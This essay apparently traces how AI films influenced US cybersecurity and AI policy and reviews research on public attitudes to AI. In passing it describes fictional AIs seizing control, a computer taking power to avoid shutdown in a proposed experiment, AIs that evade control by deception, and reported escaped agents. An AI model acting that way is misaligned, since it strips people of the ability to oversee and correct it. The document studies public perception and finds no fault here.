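In *WarGames*, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America. He starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The military has recently given this computer control of its missiles because human crews hesitated to launch them, and it keeps trying to win the game with real missiles until it learns that nobody can win. The film shows the danger of an outsider breaking into a military computer and of a machine that people can't call off.

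Reagan saw *WarGames* because one of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, was a family friend. Lasker says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that he called Nancy Reagan's office and arranged a screening at Camp David, the presidential retreat. The Reagans watched the film there on 4 June, the day after it opened.

*‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), describes what happened next, based on interviews with participants and documents from the Reagan Library. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his security advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms. He put down his notes, asked whether anyone had seen the film, and described the plot at length while some legislators hid their smiles. Then he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs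 of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

Vessey could answer so quickly because others had worried about computer break-ins for years. According to Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham knew how deeply the NSA had got into Soviet systems and assumed the Soviet Union could do the same to American ones. The engineer Willis Ware had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a computer network and move around inside it.

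Ware had also advised the film's writers. When they wondered whether a NORAD computer would really be connected to a public telephone line, he told them that officers left a line open so that they could work from home at weekends. His warning reached the president through the film, after the military had mostly ignored it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "WarGames Effect" for cases where experts help to make a frightening film in the hope that somebody will act on it. Such a film passes on a concern that experts already had, and the evidence for that concern doesn't depend on the film.

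### What the directive ordered

On 17 September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which Latham had drafted. The directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (White House, 1984), required agencies to secure every electronic system that handled classified information and to protect sensitive unclassified information in proportion to the threat. It created a steering group of senior officials and, beneath it, a committee chaired by whoever held Latham's post. It also made the director of the NSA "national manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and to approve security standards.

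Kaplan says this would have put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, including private ones. The directive's wording is milder: the government should encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies. It still alarmed Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman who didn't want a spy agency involved in Americans' daily lives, and he got a law passed that took the power away. *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), from Congress's auditors at GAO, called the directive a positive step. MEL Magazine says the committee never came into being, but the agenda for a December 1985 meeting, in the CIA's *SIG(I) on CI and Security Matters* (1985), lists the committee's minutes.

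The declassified text is about eavesdropping and break-ins, mainly by foreign governments. It contains no rule about what a computer may decide or who may launch a missile. The government had acted only on the part of the plot about the teenager's hacking.

Some of those involved remember it differently. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for the film's hero, believes that *WarGames* led both superpowers to put more people back in control of their weapons, though nothing in the directive supports this. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, remembers the film chiefly as a warning about accidental nuclear war and says it reinforced Reagan's wish to eliminate nuclear weapons. But he denies that films shaped Reagan's nuclear or Soviet policy, saying Reagan had formed his views long before.

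### Would it have happened anyway?

The government had started work on computer security before anyone at Camp David saw the film. In April 1983, according to the CIA's *Reports on Computer Security for SCI-Handling Systems* (1985), the agency's director launched a project to assess the computers that handled the most sensitive intelligence. By August, agencies had nominated dozens of critical systems, and the project's staff were deciding which to survey first, according to the CIA's *Minutes of the Working Group Meeting 16 August 1983* (1983). The NSA had run a Computer Security Center since about the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency.

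NSDD-145 also had a predecessor, a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft and a cover note dated 7 September 1983. The note says that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite the 1977 directive. The group first met on 29 August and worked from an NSA draft. The note warns that adding computers to the old policy changed its scope significantly, and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial. It doesn't mention Reagan's question or the film.

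That omission is weak evidence against the film's influence, since an official alerting his boss to a turf war had no reason to mention the film. The group met less than 12 weeks after Reagan put his question to Vessey, and could well be one of the working groups that Kaplan says the question set off. Its main innovation, the inclusion of computers, was also the subject of the film. But the NSA stood to gain a great deal from the wider policy and hardly needed a film to want it. The directive's stated reason for its scope is that computers and telecommunications were merging, which was true whether or not Reagan saw the film.

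The film probably did start an inquiry at the top of government, and the president's interest gave existing work more urgency and a better chance of getting through the bureaucracy. Without it, officials would eventually have revised the 1977 policy, perhaps more narrowly. It is unclear how much time the film saved. The draft took another year to reach Reagan's desk, and the objections in a CIA paper from February 1984, such as agencies losing the right to buy their own word processors, were unrelated to teenage hackers.

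Any urgency the film created soon faded. Kaplan writes that after Brooks's law the issue vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years. When real intrusions brought it back under Bill Clinton, senior officials had forgotten the directive or had never heard of it.

### Clips in Congress

Congressional committees considering computer crime also watched clips from *WarGames*, according to Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer interviewed by MEL Magazine. He says the film was described there as a realistic picture of the threat. In 1984 Congress passed the first federal law against hacking as part of a larger crime bill. That law led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main American law on hacking.

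Legislators also had a real case to think about. In 1983 the FBI caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, known as the 414s, who had broken into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Congress would very likely have responded even if *WarGames* had never come out. The clips probably played a smaller part, by showing people who had never used a modem what one could do. But Bankston, who calls *WarGames* his favourite film, says no single text or film has had a more direct impact on American cybersecurity policy. Even if he is right, the laws punish people who break into computers and don't address the threat from the computer itself, which is the film's most frightening character.

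### Biden and the Entity

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine and kills its crew in the opening minutes. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that Biden watched the film while relaxing at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

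Reed took for granted that Biden was already worried about AI before he watched the film, but news coverage lost that point within days. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, then quoted Reed's remark, which doesn't say so. The A.V. Club's headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, went further and implied nearly the opposite of what Reed had said, although the article itself mentioned Biden's earlier meetings on AI.

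The dates don't support the headline either. In June 2023 Biden met civil society groups in San Francisco to discuss AI and told them to take as long as they needed. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Boak and O'Brien don't say which weekend Biden saw the film, but unless it was right at the start of its run, work on the order had begun before he saw it. They also report that his science advisers and his Cabinet each met twice about AI in the months before the order.

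Reed said other things had alarmed Biden, including fake images of himself and his dog, and software that can clone a voice from three seconds of recording. These have a much clearer connection with the order than the film does. According to Boak and O'Brien, the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to make labelling AI-generated material a priority. The film may have reinforced this worry, because the Entity imitates a human voice to mislead the hero, but Reed doesn't claim that it did.

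Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government, under a law meant for national defence. It directed one federal agency to write testing standards and another to produce guidance on watermarks, and gave officials between 90 and 365 days to finish. Much of the rest dealt with subjects an action film would be unlikely to cover. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) lists privacy, equity, consumers, workers and competition among the order's aims.

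The order dealt mostly with people misusing AI or using it carelessly. One passage came close to the film, since its definition of the systems whose developers had to report to the government included those that might evade human control by deception. But the drafters could have taken this idea from AI researchers, who had been warning publicly about loss of control all spring.

Reed led the creation of the order. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of him, describes a motive unrelated to rogue machines. He and Biden believed that the big technology companies had grown arrogant and that Washington had let them. Given this distrust, the meetings and the companies' commitments, the order would almost certainly have appeared that autumn with much the same contents even without the film. Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months after it was issued, on 20 January 2025, his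 first day back in office.

Mission: Impossible might have made Biden more impatient with his staff, and no document would show it. But when Reagan asked his question, a general went to find the answer, and Kaplan can name the official who supplied it and then drafted the directive. Reed describes no such step for Biden, who found the film worrying and went on with an order that his staff were probably already writing.

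## What surveys and experiments find about viewers

To learn how films affect viewers, researchers have compared people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, and have shown films to some volunteers but not to others. Science fiction fans in one American survey liked AI more than other people did, while fans in Young and Carpenter's survey were more hostile to autonomous weapons. Much of the apparent conflict between such results comes from differences in who the viewers were and what the researchers asked them.

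### How familiar the films are

Most Americans have seen a film about AI. In a 2016 CBS News poll that asked about several, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, only 19 per cent said they had seen none of them (cited in Kelley, Yang and colleagues, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, 2021). A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers is unreliable, because people who have seen none of these films probably differ from everyone else in age, taste and interest in technology. Researchers therefore tend to compare frequent viewers with occasional ones.

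Experts discussing what shapes public opinion of AI name *The Terminator* more often than any other film, but few people mention it or other films unprompted. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people, fewer than 2 per cent, named the Terminator or Skynet, and 15 named *I, Robot* or Will Smith. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal) reports a British survey that asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*.

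At least a quarter of the answers in each survey mentioned robots. Many of the American answers were a single word, and someone who wrote "robots" may still have been picturing the Terminator. But most people did not think first of a takeover. Only 56 of the Americans, or 3 per cent, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world.

### Fans who like AI

The University of Delaware reported in August 2020 that, in the same American survey, 67 per cent of people who often watched science fiction wanted more development of AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch it. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because science fiction films so often portray AI negatively.

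The most likely explanation is self-selection: people choose what they watch. Someone who enjoys new gadgets will probably watch more science fiction and also think better of AI, even if the films don't influence her. When Brewer and colleagues published their full analysis two years later, they adjusted for how often people followed technology news and talked about technology, how much they relied on it, and how far they deferred to scientists. They also adjusted for politics, religious attendance, age, sex, education, income and ethnicity. Science fiction viewing was then no longer significantly associated with support for AI.

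Such adjustments can remove part of a real effect. Suppose *Star Trek* makes a teenager curious about technology, which leads her to follow technology news and eventually to form a good opinion of AI. An analysis that compares her only with people who follow the news equally closely will miss this effect of *Star Trek*. Self-selection is still the simpler explanation, since it doesn't require films about dangerous AI to have improved viewers' opinions of AI.

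The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again that autumn to see whose opinions had changed. They measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, combining answers about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. People who had followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than people who seldom followed it. Science fiction viewing predicted almost no change. Allowing for chance, people who watched it nearly every day ended up at most about 0.12 points less favourable than people who rarely watched, and may have ended up slightly more favourable.

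This is good evidence that six more months of watching science fiction did not turn people against AI. It is much weaker evidence against cultivation, the slow shift in viewers' outlook, because most of that shift would have happened before the first interview. By March 2020, takeover films had probably already had most of their effect on an adult who had been watching them since 1984.

### News and conversation

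Although there was no overall effect, the results differed among viewers. For people who regularly followed technology news, the researchers' model predicted an autumn score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch the genre. For people who didn't follow such news, it predicted nearly the same score whether they watched science fiction or not. By contrast, fans who regularly talked about technology had a lower predicted score (1.77) than fans who never talked about it (2.65).

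Brewer and colleagues suggest that the tone of the news explains the first pattern. They examined 114 reports on AI from major American newspapers and broadcasters between March and October 2020. About 55 per cent presented AI as a source of progress, and 33 per cent as something that could get out of control or cause a catastrophe. A fan who read such coverage might have found friendly film robots more plausible and hostile ones exaggerated. They also suggest that people prefer to talk about menacing machines because these are more dramatic.

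Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers didn't record which films people watched or what they said to their friends. Adding these combinations to the model, along with a third for news and conversation, explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's scores. The lowest prediction describes an unusual person, since the average respondent watched science fiction only a few times a month.

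An experiment by some of the same researchers gives stronger evidence that a film image and a news message can reinforce each other. They presented AI to people as either a form of progress or a danger, and paired the message with pictures of either menacing machines, such as Skynet and Ultron, or helpful robots. Support for AI was lowest among people who received the warning with the menacing pictures, and highest among those who received the hopeful message with the friendly ones. Self-selection can't explain this, because the researchers decided who saw what. But the experiment used still pictures, so its results may apply better to news articles illustrated with a Terminator than to two-hour films.

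### People who find the films realistic

Whether viewers believe a film may matter more than whether they watch it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 Americans chosen to match the census on age, education and gender. Of these, 560 named entertainment as a source of their information about AI, 572 named the news, and many named both. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than the others to say that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to say that it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who named the news.

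The researchers found a clearer pattern when they asked whether entertainment shows AI realistically. They report that people who thought so were 1.3 times as likely to believe AI could take over the world. Of the 455 people who found the portrayals realistic, 108 (24 per cent) believed this, compared with 33 of the 175 who found them unrealistic (19 per cent). Chance alone could produce a gap of about 7 points between groups of this size, so a 5-point gap is weak evidence of any difference. The researchers report a statistically significant result, perhaps because their test also included people with no opinion about realism.

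Among people who were either optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future, 83 per cent of those who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 per cent of those who found them unrealistic. Those who found them realistic were also much more willing to imagine feeling affection for an AI. If entertainment was shaping their beliefs, it seems to have encouraged hope at least as much as fear. Beliefs could also shape how people judge entertainment, since anyone who already expects a robot war has a reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

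About 51 per cent of respondents considered the AI in *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 35 per cent for the *Terminator* films and 29 per cent for *The Matrix*. Viewers may find a takeover meant to protect people easier to believe in than a war of extermination, but respondents may instead have been judging the household robots in *I, Robot*, which carry shopping and walk dogs. Only 20 per cent called the film's portrayal of AI negative, so perhaps VIKI, the AI that attempts the takeover, was not what they remembered first.

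Before the survey, the researchers held discussions with students and staff at the University of Texas, showing them clips from films including *Terminator 2* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Only one participant thought an AI doomsday was realistic, and that person rejected the film version. The participant expected a machine "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" to destroy the world by accident while trying to improve some product, which is an example of a misspecified goal. The researchers used the clips to start a conversation, so the discussions can't show whether watching them changed anyone's mind.

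### What worries people in Britain

Cave and colleagues asked 1,078 British adults directly about common ideas of AI's future, and weighted the sample to represent the country. Some had never heard of AI and left the survey early. The others read eight short statements, four hopeful and four fearful. One, which the researchers called the uprising narrative, said that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Among respondents, 44 per cent had come across this idea, 45 per cent were concerned by it and 7 per cent were excited. About 30 per cent thought it likely to come true, and 16 per cent thought it unlikely.

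They were slightly more worried by the statement that people might come to rely too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs, relationships and social life. Of those surveyed, 51 per cent were concerned about this and 35 per cent thought it likely. This scenario is closer to Forster's *The Machine Stops* than to *The Terminator*, and the result suggests that the public can worry about a gradual, passive loss of control without a murderous robot to represent it. However, the statement also mentions jobs, and many people may have been thinking about their wages.

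The uprising statement is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't mention an uprising, and a computer could be more powerful than its users and still obey them. People who said they had heard the idea could have come across it in any medium or in conversation, since the question covered both.

Men were more likely than women to have heard the uprising narrative, by 48 per cent to 39 per cent, and people with more education and income were more likely to have heard it than people with less. In Brewer and colleagues' American survey, the same groups were more supportive of AI, though they should be among the most hostile if hearing the story made people hostile. This fits poorly with the idea that stories alone have frightened the public, but the comparison is limited because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

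### What changes after people watch a film

For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two feature films from 2012, to avoid self-selection. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia makes friends with the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, has no robot and is about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. After the film, and again about two weeks later, the students said how clearly they could imagine robots caring for old people, how well such robots fitted their own principles, and whether they would use one.

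Students who had seen *Robot & Frank* had a much clearer idea of what a care robot could do, scoring a full point higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Almost all of that difference remained two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one, scoring 0.16 points higher immediately after the film and 0.12 points higher later. With so few students, chance could easily have produced either gap, and the experiment might also have missed a real effect of half a point.

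The researchers nevertheless concluded that science fiction increases acceptance of robots, through an indirect path. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots suited them, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first link is based on the random assignment of films. The other two are correlations, and students who already liked robots may have reported both a clear idea of them and a wish to have one. The researchers acknowledged that a clearer idea of robots might put some people off, which could cancel the benefit.

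The safest conclusion is that a film can teach people what a technology would be like, and that they remember what they learn. A film about a dangerous robot might teach a different lesson just as effectively. The students found both films equally absorbing, and how absorbed each student was didn't alter the results. This doesn't support the view that narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, makes a film more persuasive, but 56 people are too few to reject it.

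Larger experiments have shown that fiction can change moral judgements as well as knowledge. *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) tested dystopian stories in which young heroes fight an oppressive society. The first experiment randomly divided 272 adults into three groups. One read a passage from *The Hunger Games* and watched scenes from the film, another did the same with *Divergent*, and the third answered the questions before seeing anything. All of them rated how justified various actions against an unjust government would be, from 0 to 100. The average rating for armed rebellion was 13 in the group that saw nothing first, 22 after *The Hunger Games* and 24 after *Divergent*.

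Violence on screen might have caused this by itself, so the second experiment included scenes from the *Fast & Furious* action films, which had no significant effect. *The Hunger Games* again raised the rating for armed rebellion, from 22 to 31. In the third experiment, some students read and watched news about real protests in Thailand. Those who saw *The Hunger Games* instead rated violent protest 7 points higher than the news group. They rated it only about 5 points higher than students who had seen nothing, a difference that could have been chance. About 700 young people took part in the second and third experiments combined.

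In their summary for Good Authority, the researchers describe the effects as increases of seven or eight percentage points. These are points on the rating scale, not the share of viewers who became supporters of rebellion. Even after watching, the average viewer rated armed rebellion much closer to unjustifiable than to justifiable. The researchers also used a one-sided statistical test, which can detect only increases and makes them easier to confirm.

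Neither story is about AI, so the results can't be applied directly to takeover films, though they suggest what to look for. *The Hunger Games* made people more willing to approve of what its heroes do, but it did not lower their trust in politicians, even though its rulers are cruel. Similarly, an audience that watches Spooner destroy VIKI might come away with a higher opinion of people who fight back without changing its beliefs about how likely a takeover is.

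### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a story in which a machine takes over to protect people. Ultron appeared in both the picture experiment and the Texas discussions, but the researchers didn't distinguish his motive from Skynet's in either. The Americans who rated *I, Robot* for realism didn't say what they thought of VIKI's argument, and none of the eight statements in the British survey describes a machine that takes charge for people's own good.

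A fairly cheap experiment could fill this gap. Researchers could write two versions of a short story in which a computer seizes power, either to avoid being switched off or to prevent a war, and keep everything else the same. They would give each version to a random half of the readers, then ask readers how much they fear AI and whether they would let an AI overrule an elected government to save lives. Comparing the two groups would show whether the war-prevention version made readers more afraid, more willing to hand over control, or both.

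### How the question changes the answer

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Young and Carpenter asked about autonomous weapons, while Brewer and colleagues asked about AI in general. A science fiction fan can want better medical software and oppose armed robots without contradiction. The studies also define exposure differently, as a lifetime of mixed science fiction, a reminder of film titles, or one gentle comedy about a burglar and his robot. A measure of how much science fiction people watch doesn't distinguish Skynet from Data, the helpful android in *Star Trek*, so opposite effects could cancel out.

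Opinion about AI is also unusually hard to measure. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* lists several reasons, including that attitudes have many sides and that "AI" means many things and its meaning keeps changing. The share of people who seem to worry about a takeover depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The table includes the two polls on AI as a threat to civilisation, by Reuters/Ipsos and Politico.

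| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brewer and colleagues, US, March 2020 | The first thing that comes to mind about AI | 3 per cent mentioned a takeover or the end of the world |
| Nader and colleagues, US, spring 2020 | To select everything AI can do from a list | 19 per cent selected "take over the world" |
| Cave and colleagues, UK, published 2019 | How likely computers are to become more powerful than people | 30 per cent said likely |
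| Reuters/Ipsos, US, May 2023 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 61 per cent feared it could |
| Politico, US, September 2026 | Whether AI could threaten civilisation | 63 per cent feared it could |

The surveys in the table asked different questions, so they can't show how much of the large apparent increase in fear since 2020 is due to changing opinions. Some of the increase may be real, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and prominent researchers issued public warnings the following spring. But agreeing that AI could threaten civilisation takes less conviction than thinking of a takeover without being asked, and the same person could easily do the first and not the second.

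### Old films and recent fears

The two most recent polls are the easiest to compare. The share of Americans who were worried was only 2 points higher in the second, even though it was taken three years later and after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Different organisations ran the polls, so the difference could come from sampling or small differences in wording. Most Americans were already worried at the time of the first poll.

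Films that people have known for decades can't by themselves explain a sudden rise in fear. *The Terminator* was as familiar in 2020 as in 2023, so if opinion did shift sharply between those years, something else must have changed. The films could still help explain why so many people were already afraid in May 2023, when they had seen little real AI misbehaviour. The experts' warnings that spring could also explain it, and a single poll can't separate the effects of the two.

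Old films could also affect how people react to new events. In 2020, when most coverage was favourable, science fiction fans who followed technology news became more supportive of AI than other news followers. If the researchers were right that fans learned from the news which fictional machines to take seriously, a year of reports about escaped agents could have the reverse effect and make Skynet seem less far-fetched. Stories also seem to keep affecting people who already know them. In Jones and Paris's experiments, people who already knew *The Hunger Games* responded to it at least as strongly as newcomers did, as far as one can tell from the numbers.

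Researchers could test whether takeover films shape how people interpret AI news by interviewing the same people before and after an alarming AI incident. If the films do, fear should rise more among frequent viewers than among people who follow the news just as closely but rarely watch those films. If fear rises equally in both groups, the news is probably frightening enough without the films.

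## How young adults in Budapest use science fiction to picture the future

People can picture a robot uprising in detail without expecting one. Most surveys ask only what people expect, so they can't show which futures people can imagine or where those images come from. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) asked 60 students in Budapest about both. The students could describe terrible futures with AI much more easily than good ones, but hardly any thought the terrible ones would happen as they do in films.

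### Two separate questions

The students were between 19 and 23. None studied a scientific or technical subject or worked in IT, because the researchers wanted to hear from people without expert knowledge. Only 15 said they liked science fiction. Thirty of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

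Each interview lasted between 30 minutes and an hour and began with the student saying what AI and robots brought to mind. The interviewer asked the student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely. Separately, the student said what they thought would probably happen. What students imagined could differ a lot from what they expected. A student might describe a war against robots at length but think it very unlikely, or expect better hospitals without describing them further.

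### Where the bad futures came from

One student imagined a bad future that began with everything in flames and people fighting robots, followed by a robot dictatorship with the remaining humans living in smaller communities. He added that he had probably got this from a film whose title he didn't know. Many students' first image came from *The Terminator*. Others mentioned *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. About a third used a title as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!"

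Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked about it, compared with about 11 per cent of respondents in Brewer and colleagues' American survey. Most of that difference probably comes from the method, since many of the Americans gave one-word answers, while the students talked for at least half an hour, partly about the worst future they could think of.

Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people who feel unaffected may still draw on it. However, 43 of the other 52 students mentioned it too, nearly the same proportion, so mentioning science fiction doesn't distinguish the students who felt influenced from those who didn't. The eight may have been wrong about not being influenced, or they may have used film titles only because everyone understands them.

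Some students knew the plots without having seen the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another, who never watches science fiction, had picked up the idea of an AI takeover from other people and internet jokes.

### The imagination gap

When the interviewers asked students to describe a good future, most answers became short and vague. Students hoped for better health care and education, or for robots that would do dangerous jobs. The most common theme was ease, with machines to wash the dishes and houses that respond to voice commands. A few students described a good future in detail, but most imagined the present with more convenient appliances.

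Films did little to help the students picture a hopeful future. The few they mentioned as hopeful included *Elysium*, in which the rich live on a space station above a ruined Earth, and *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a computer program that eventually leaves him. Some students borrowed pleasant scenes from the start of a film, before things go wrong.

Vicsek and Pinter use the term "imagination gap" to mean that people can describe bad AI futures far more fully than good ones. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some said the good one was easier, but the researchers suspected wishful thinking because these students said they wanted to stay optimistic.

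The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" also offer people a life of ease. One student came close to Williamson's objection when she described a bad future in which robots do everything and people sit at home feeling useless, as in the animated film *WALL-E*. Several of the good futures would turn into her bad one with only a little more automation. The researchers' list of main fears includes uprisings and machine dictatorships, but not a machine that takes power for people's own good.

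### What the students expected

Only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. Nearly all the others found some truth in it, which one described as "terribly amplified". That answer covers a wide range of beliefs, since it could have come from a student who thought robots would take some jobs or from one who thought robots might one day take over.

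The students typically placed the worst futures 100 to 200 years away, and even then doubted they would be as extreme as in the films. They thought modest improvements, such as robots that help around the house, were more achievable. The interviews may have encouraged them to think far ahead, because the long-term questions covered the next 50 to 100 years, but many students placed disaster even later. Vicsek and Pinter point to psychological research suggesting that people are less motivated to act on threats that seem distant. If so, a film could depict a takeover vividly and still leave viewers feeling that somebody else will have to deal with it.

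A few students found the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. The researchers call this a boomerang effect.

### After ChatGPT

In the first round of interviews, several students had used nothing more advanced than digital assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. Science fiction was often their main source of ideas. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney and based more of their expectations on that experience. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that AI wouldn't produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever, but hardly anyone assumed this in the second round.

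Using AI made the films seem less far-fetched to some students, because chatbots could already hold a fluent conversation. Others thought it had shown them how much the films exaggerate. Students still found it hard to describe good futures, since knowing what a chatbot can do doesn't help anyone decide what kind of society they want.

The two rounds involved different groups of 30 people, so some of the change could be chance. News coverage of AI also grew between the rounds. But several students in the second round said their own views had shifted, which supports the idea that experience had replaced some of what they knew from films.

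### Hopes and fears in British discussion groups

An earlier British study found that people took the hopes in science fiction more seriously than the fears. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, brought together 133 people in 20 groups to discuss genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology. The participants named more than 40 books and films. They pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones long before anyone owned one, and expected more such inventions to come true. They were more likely to laugh at the dangers, such as tiny robots getting out of control.

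The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Budapest students also thought modest improvements more likely than disasters. The British participants, however, had plenty of stories to illustrate their hopes. They were mostly discussing gadgets and medical treatments, which are common in science fiction, while the Hungarian interviewers asked about the future as a whole. One young British woman described *I, Robot* as a film about robots taking over, but she picked out its self-parking cars, and several other teenagers in her group liked the idea of such cars.

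The British groups were most worried about GM crops, the technology they connected least with fiction, and least worried about nanotechnology, which many of them knew only from fiction. Their objections to GM crops were about food, the countryside and the power of large companies. Three technologies are too few to establish a rule, but this case shows that a technology can alarm people without the influence of films. Only one group seriously confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and relied on films to work out what human cloning involved.

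People can also use fiction to dismiss a fear. One British participant brought up "Franken foods" because she found the panic over GM crops ridiculous. Vicsek and Pinter see a similar danger with AI, since people may reject a real concern because it sounds like a film plot. Kitzinger later argued that scientists sometimes do this too, when they blame science fiction for the public's fears and so avoid having to answer them. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatását* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, summarises her argument.

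### Does the gap limit public debate?

Vicsek and Pinter argue that the imagination gap matters for democracy because people need detailed pictures of good futures to debate which one they want. Without such pictures, they argue, politics can do little more than react to harm. The interviews support only the start of this argument, that students described bad futures more fully than good ones and used films to do so. The researchers inferred that a shortage of hopeful stories had caused the gap and that the gap weakens public debate, but nobody in the study took part in a debate.

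The explanation for the gap is plausible, and some students gave it themselves. One said that films show bad futures more often because they offer more drama than a world where everyone is happy. But good futures may be harder to describe regardless of what people watch. A good society needs many things to go right, and people disagree about what those are, whereas a single event can cause a catastrophe. Stories about dangerous inventions are much older than cinema, and Pintér finds forerunners in Greek myths such as Pandora's box. Film-makers may produce disasters partly because audiences already find them easier to picture.

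Researchers could test this by asking students to imagine good and bad futures for something that rarely appears in films, such as farming. If the gap were just as wide, films about AI couldn't be the main cause. Researchers could also give a random half of the students a detailed, hopeful story about AI and see whether those students later described a good future of their own more fully, without just repeating the story.

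The political claim is harder to test. People can campaign without picturing a utopia, and many reforms began as attempts to stop a particular harm. A voter can demand a ban on autonomous weapons without knowing what an ideal world would look like. The argument is more convincing for questions such as who should own and benefit from AI systems, because people who have never pictured a different arrangement may not realise they could ask for one.

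Sixty students are enough to reveal a pattern and suggest reasons for it, but not to show how common it is. Even in a random sample of that size, chance could shift a result such as 50 out of 60 by about nine percentage points in either direction. This sample wasn't random, and university students in a capital city are younger and better educated than most Hungarians. The researchers acknowledge that they can't generalise statistically from this sample. They also don't report how many words students devoted to each kind of future, so the size of the gap is unknown.

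### Realistic stories or utopian ones

In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, based on interviews with 25 academics in 2020, Jennifer Chubb and two colleagues had already complained of missing stories. One academic spoke of a "story crisis", and many felt that popular stories present AI either as a threat or as the answer to everything. Chubb and her colleagues therefore called for realistic stories that involve a wider range of people and deal with everyday uses, such as sorting the post or managing supplies, though one academic admitted that many of these stories would be boring.

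Vicsek and Pinter want more ambitious stories that portray a better society without hiding its inequalities behind new technology. Their interviews partly support this, because the students could already imagine small everyday improvements but had trouble imagining anything larger. Realistic stories might still correct mistakes about what AI can do. One of Chubb's academics also regretted that very few young people have stories of abundance, leisure or new freedoms, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither study tested whether reading such stories makes a difference.

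A hopeful story can also make giving up control look attractive, as Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" may do. A technology company could tell a similar story to promote its products, and Vicsek and Pinter warn against visions that serve such interests.

They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In June 2026, Pinter asked an audience to try a simple version by sketching an ideal world in 2060 and then thinking back from it (Qubit, *Pintér Róbert*, 2026). The method makes people spell out what they want, but a group could agree on a future that nobody knows how to reach.

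### The warnings of autumn 2026

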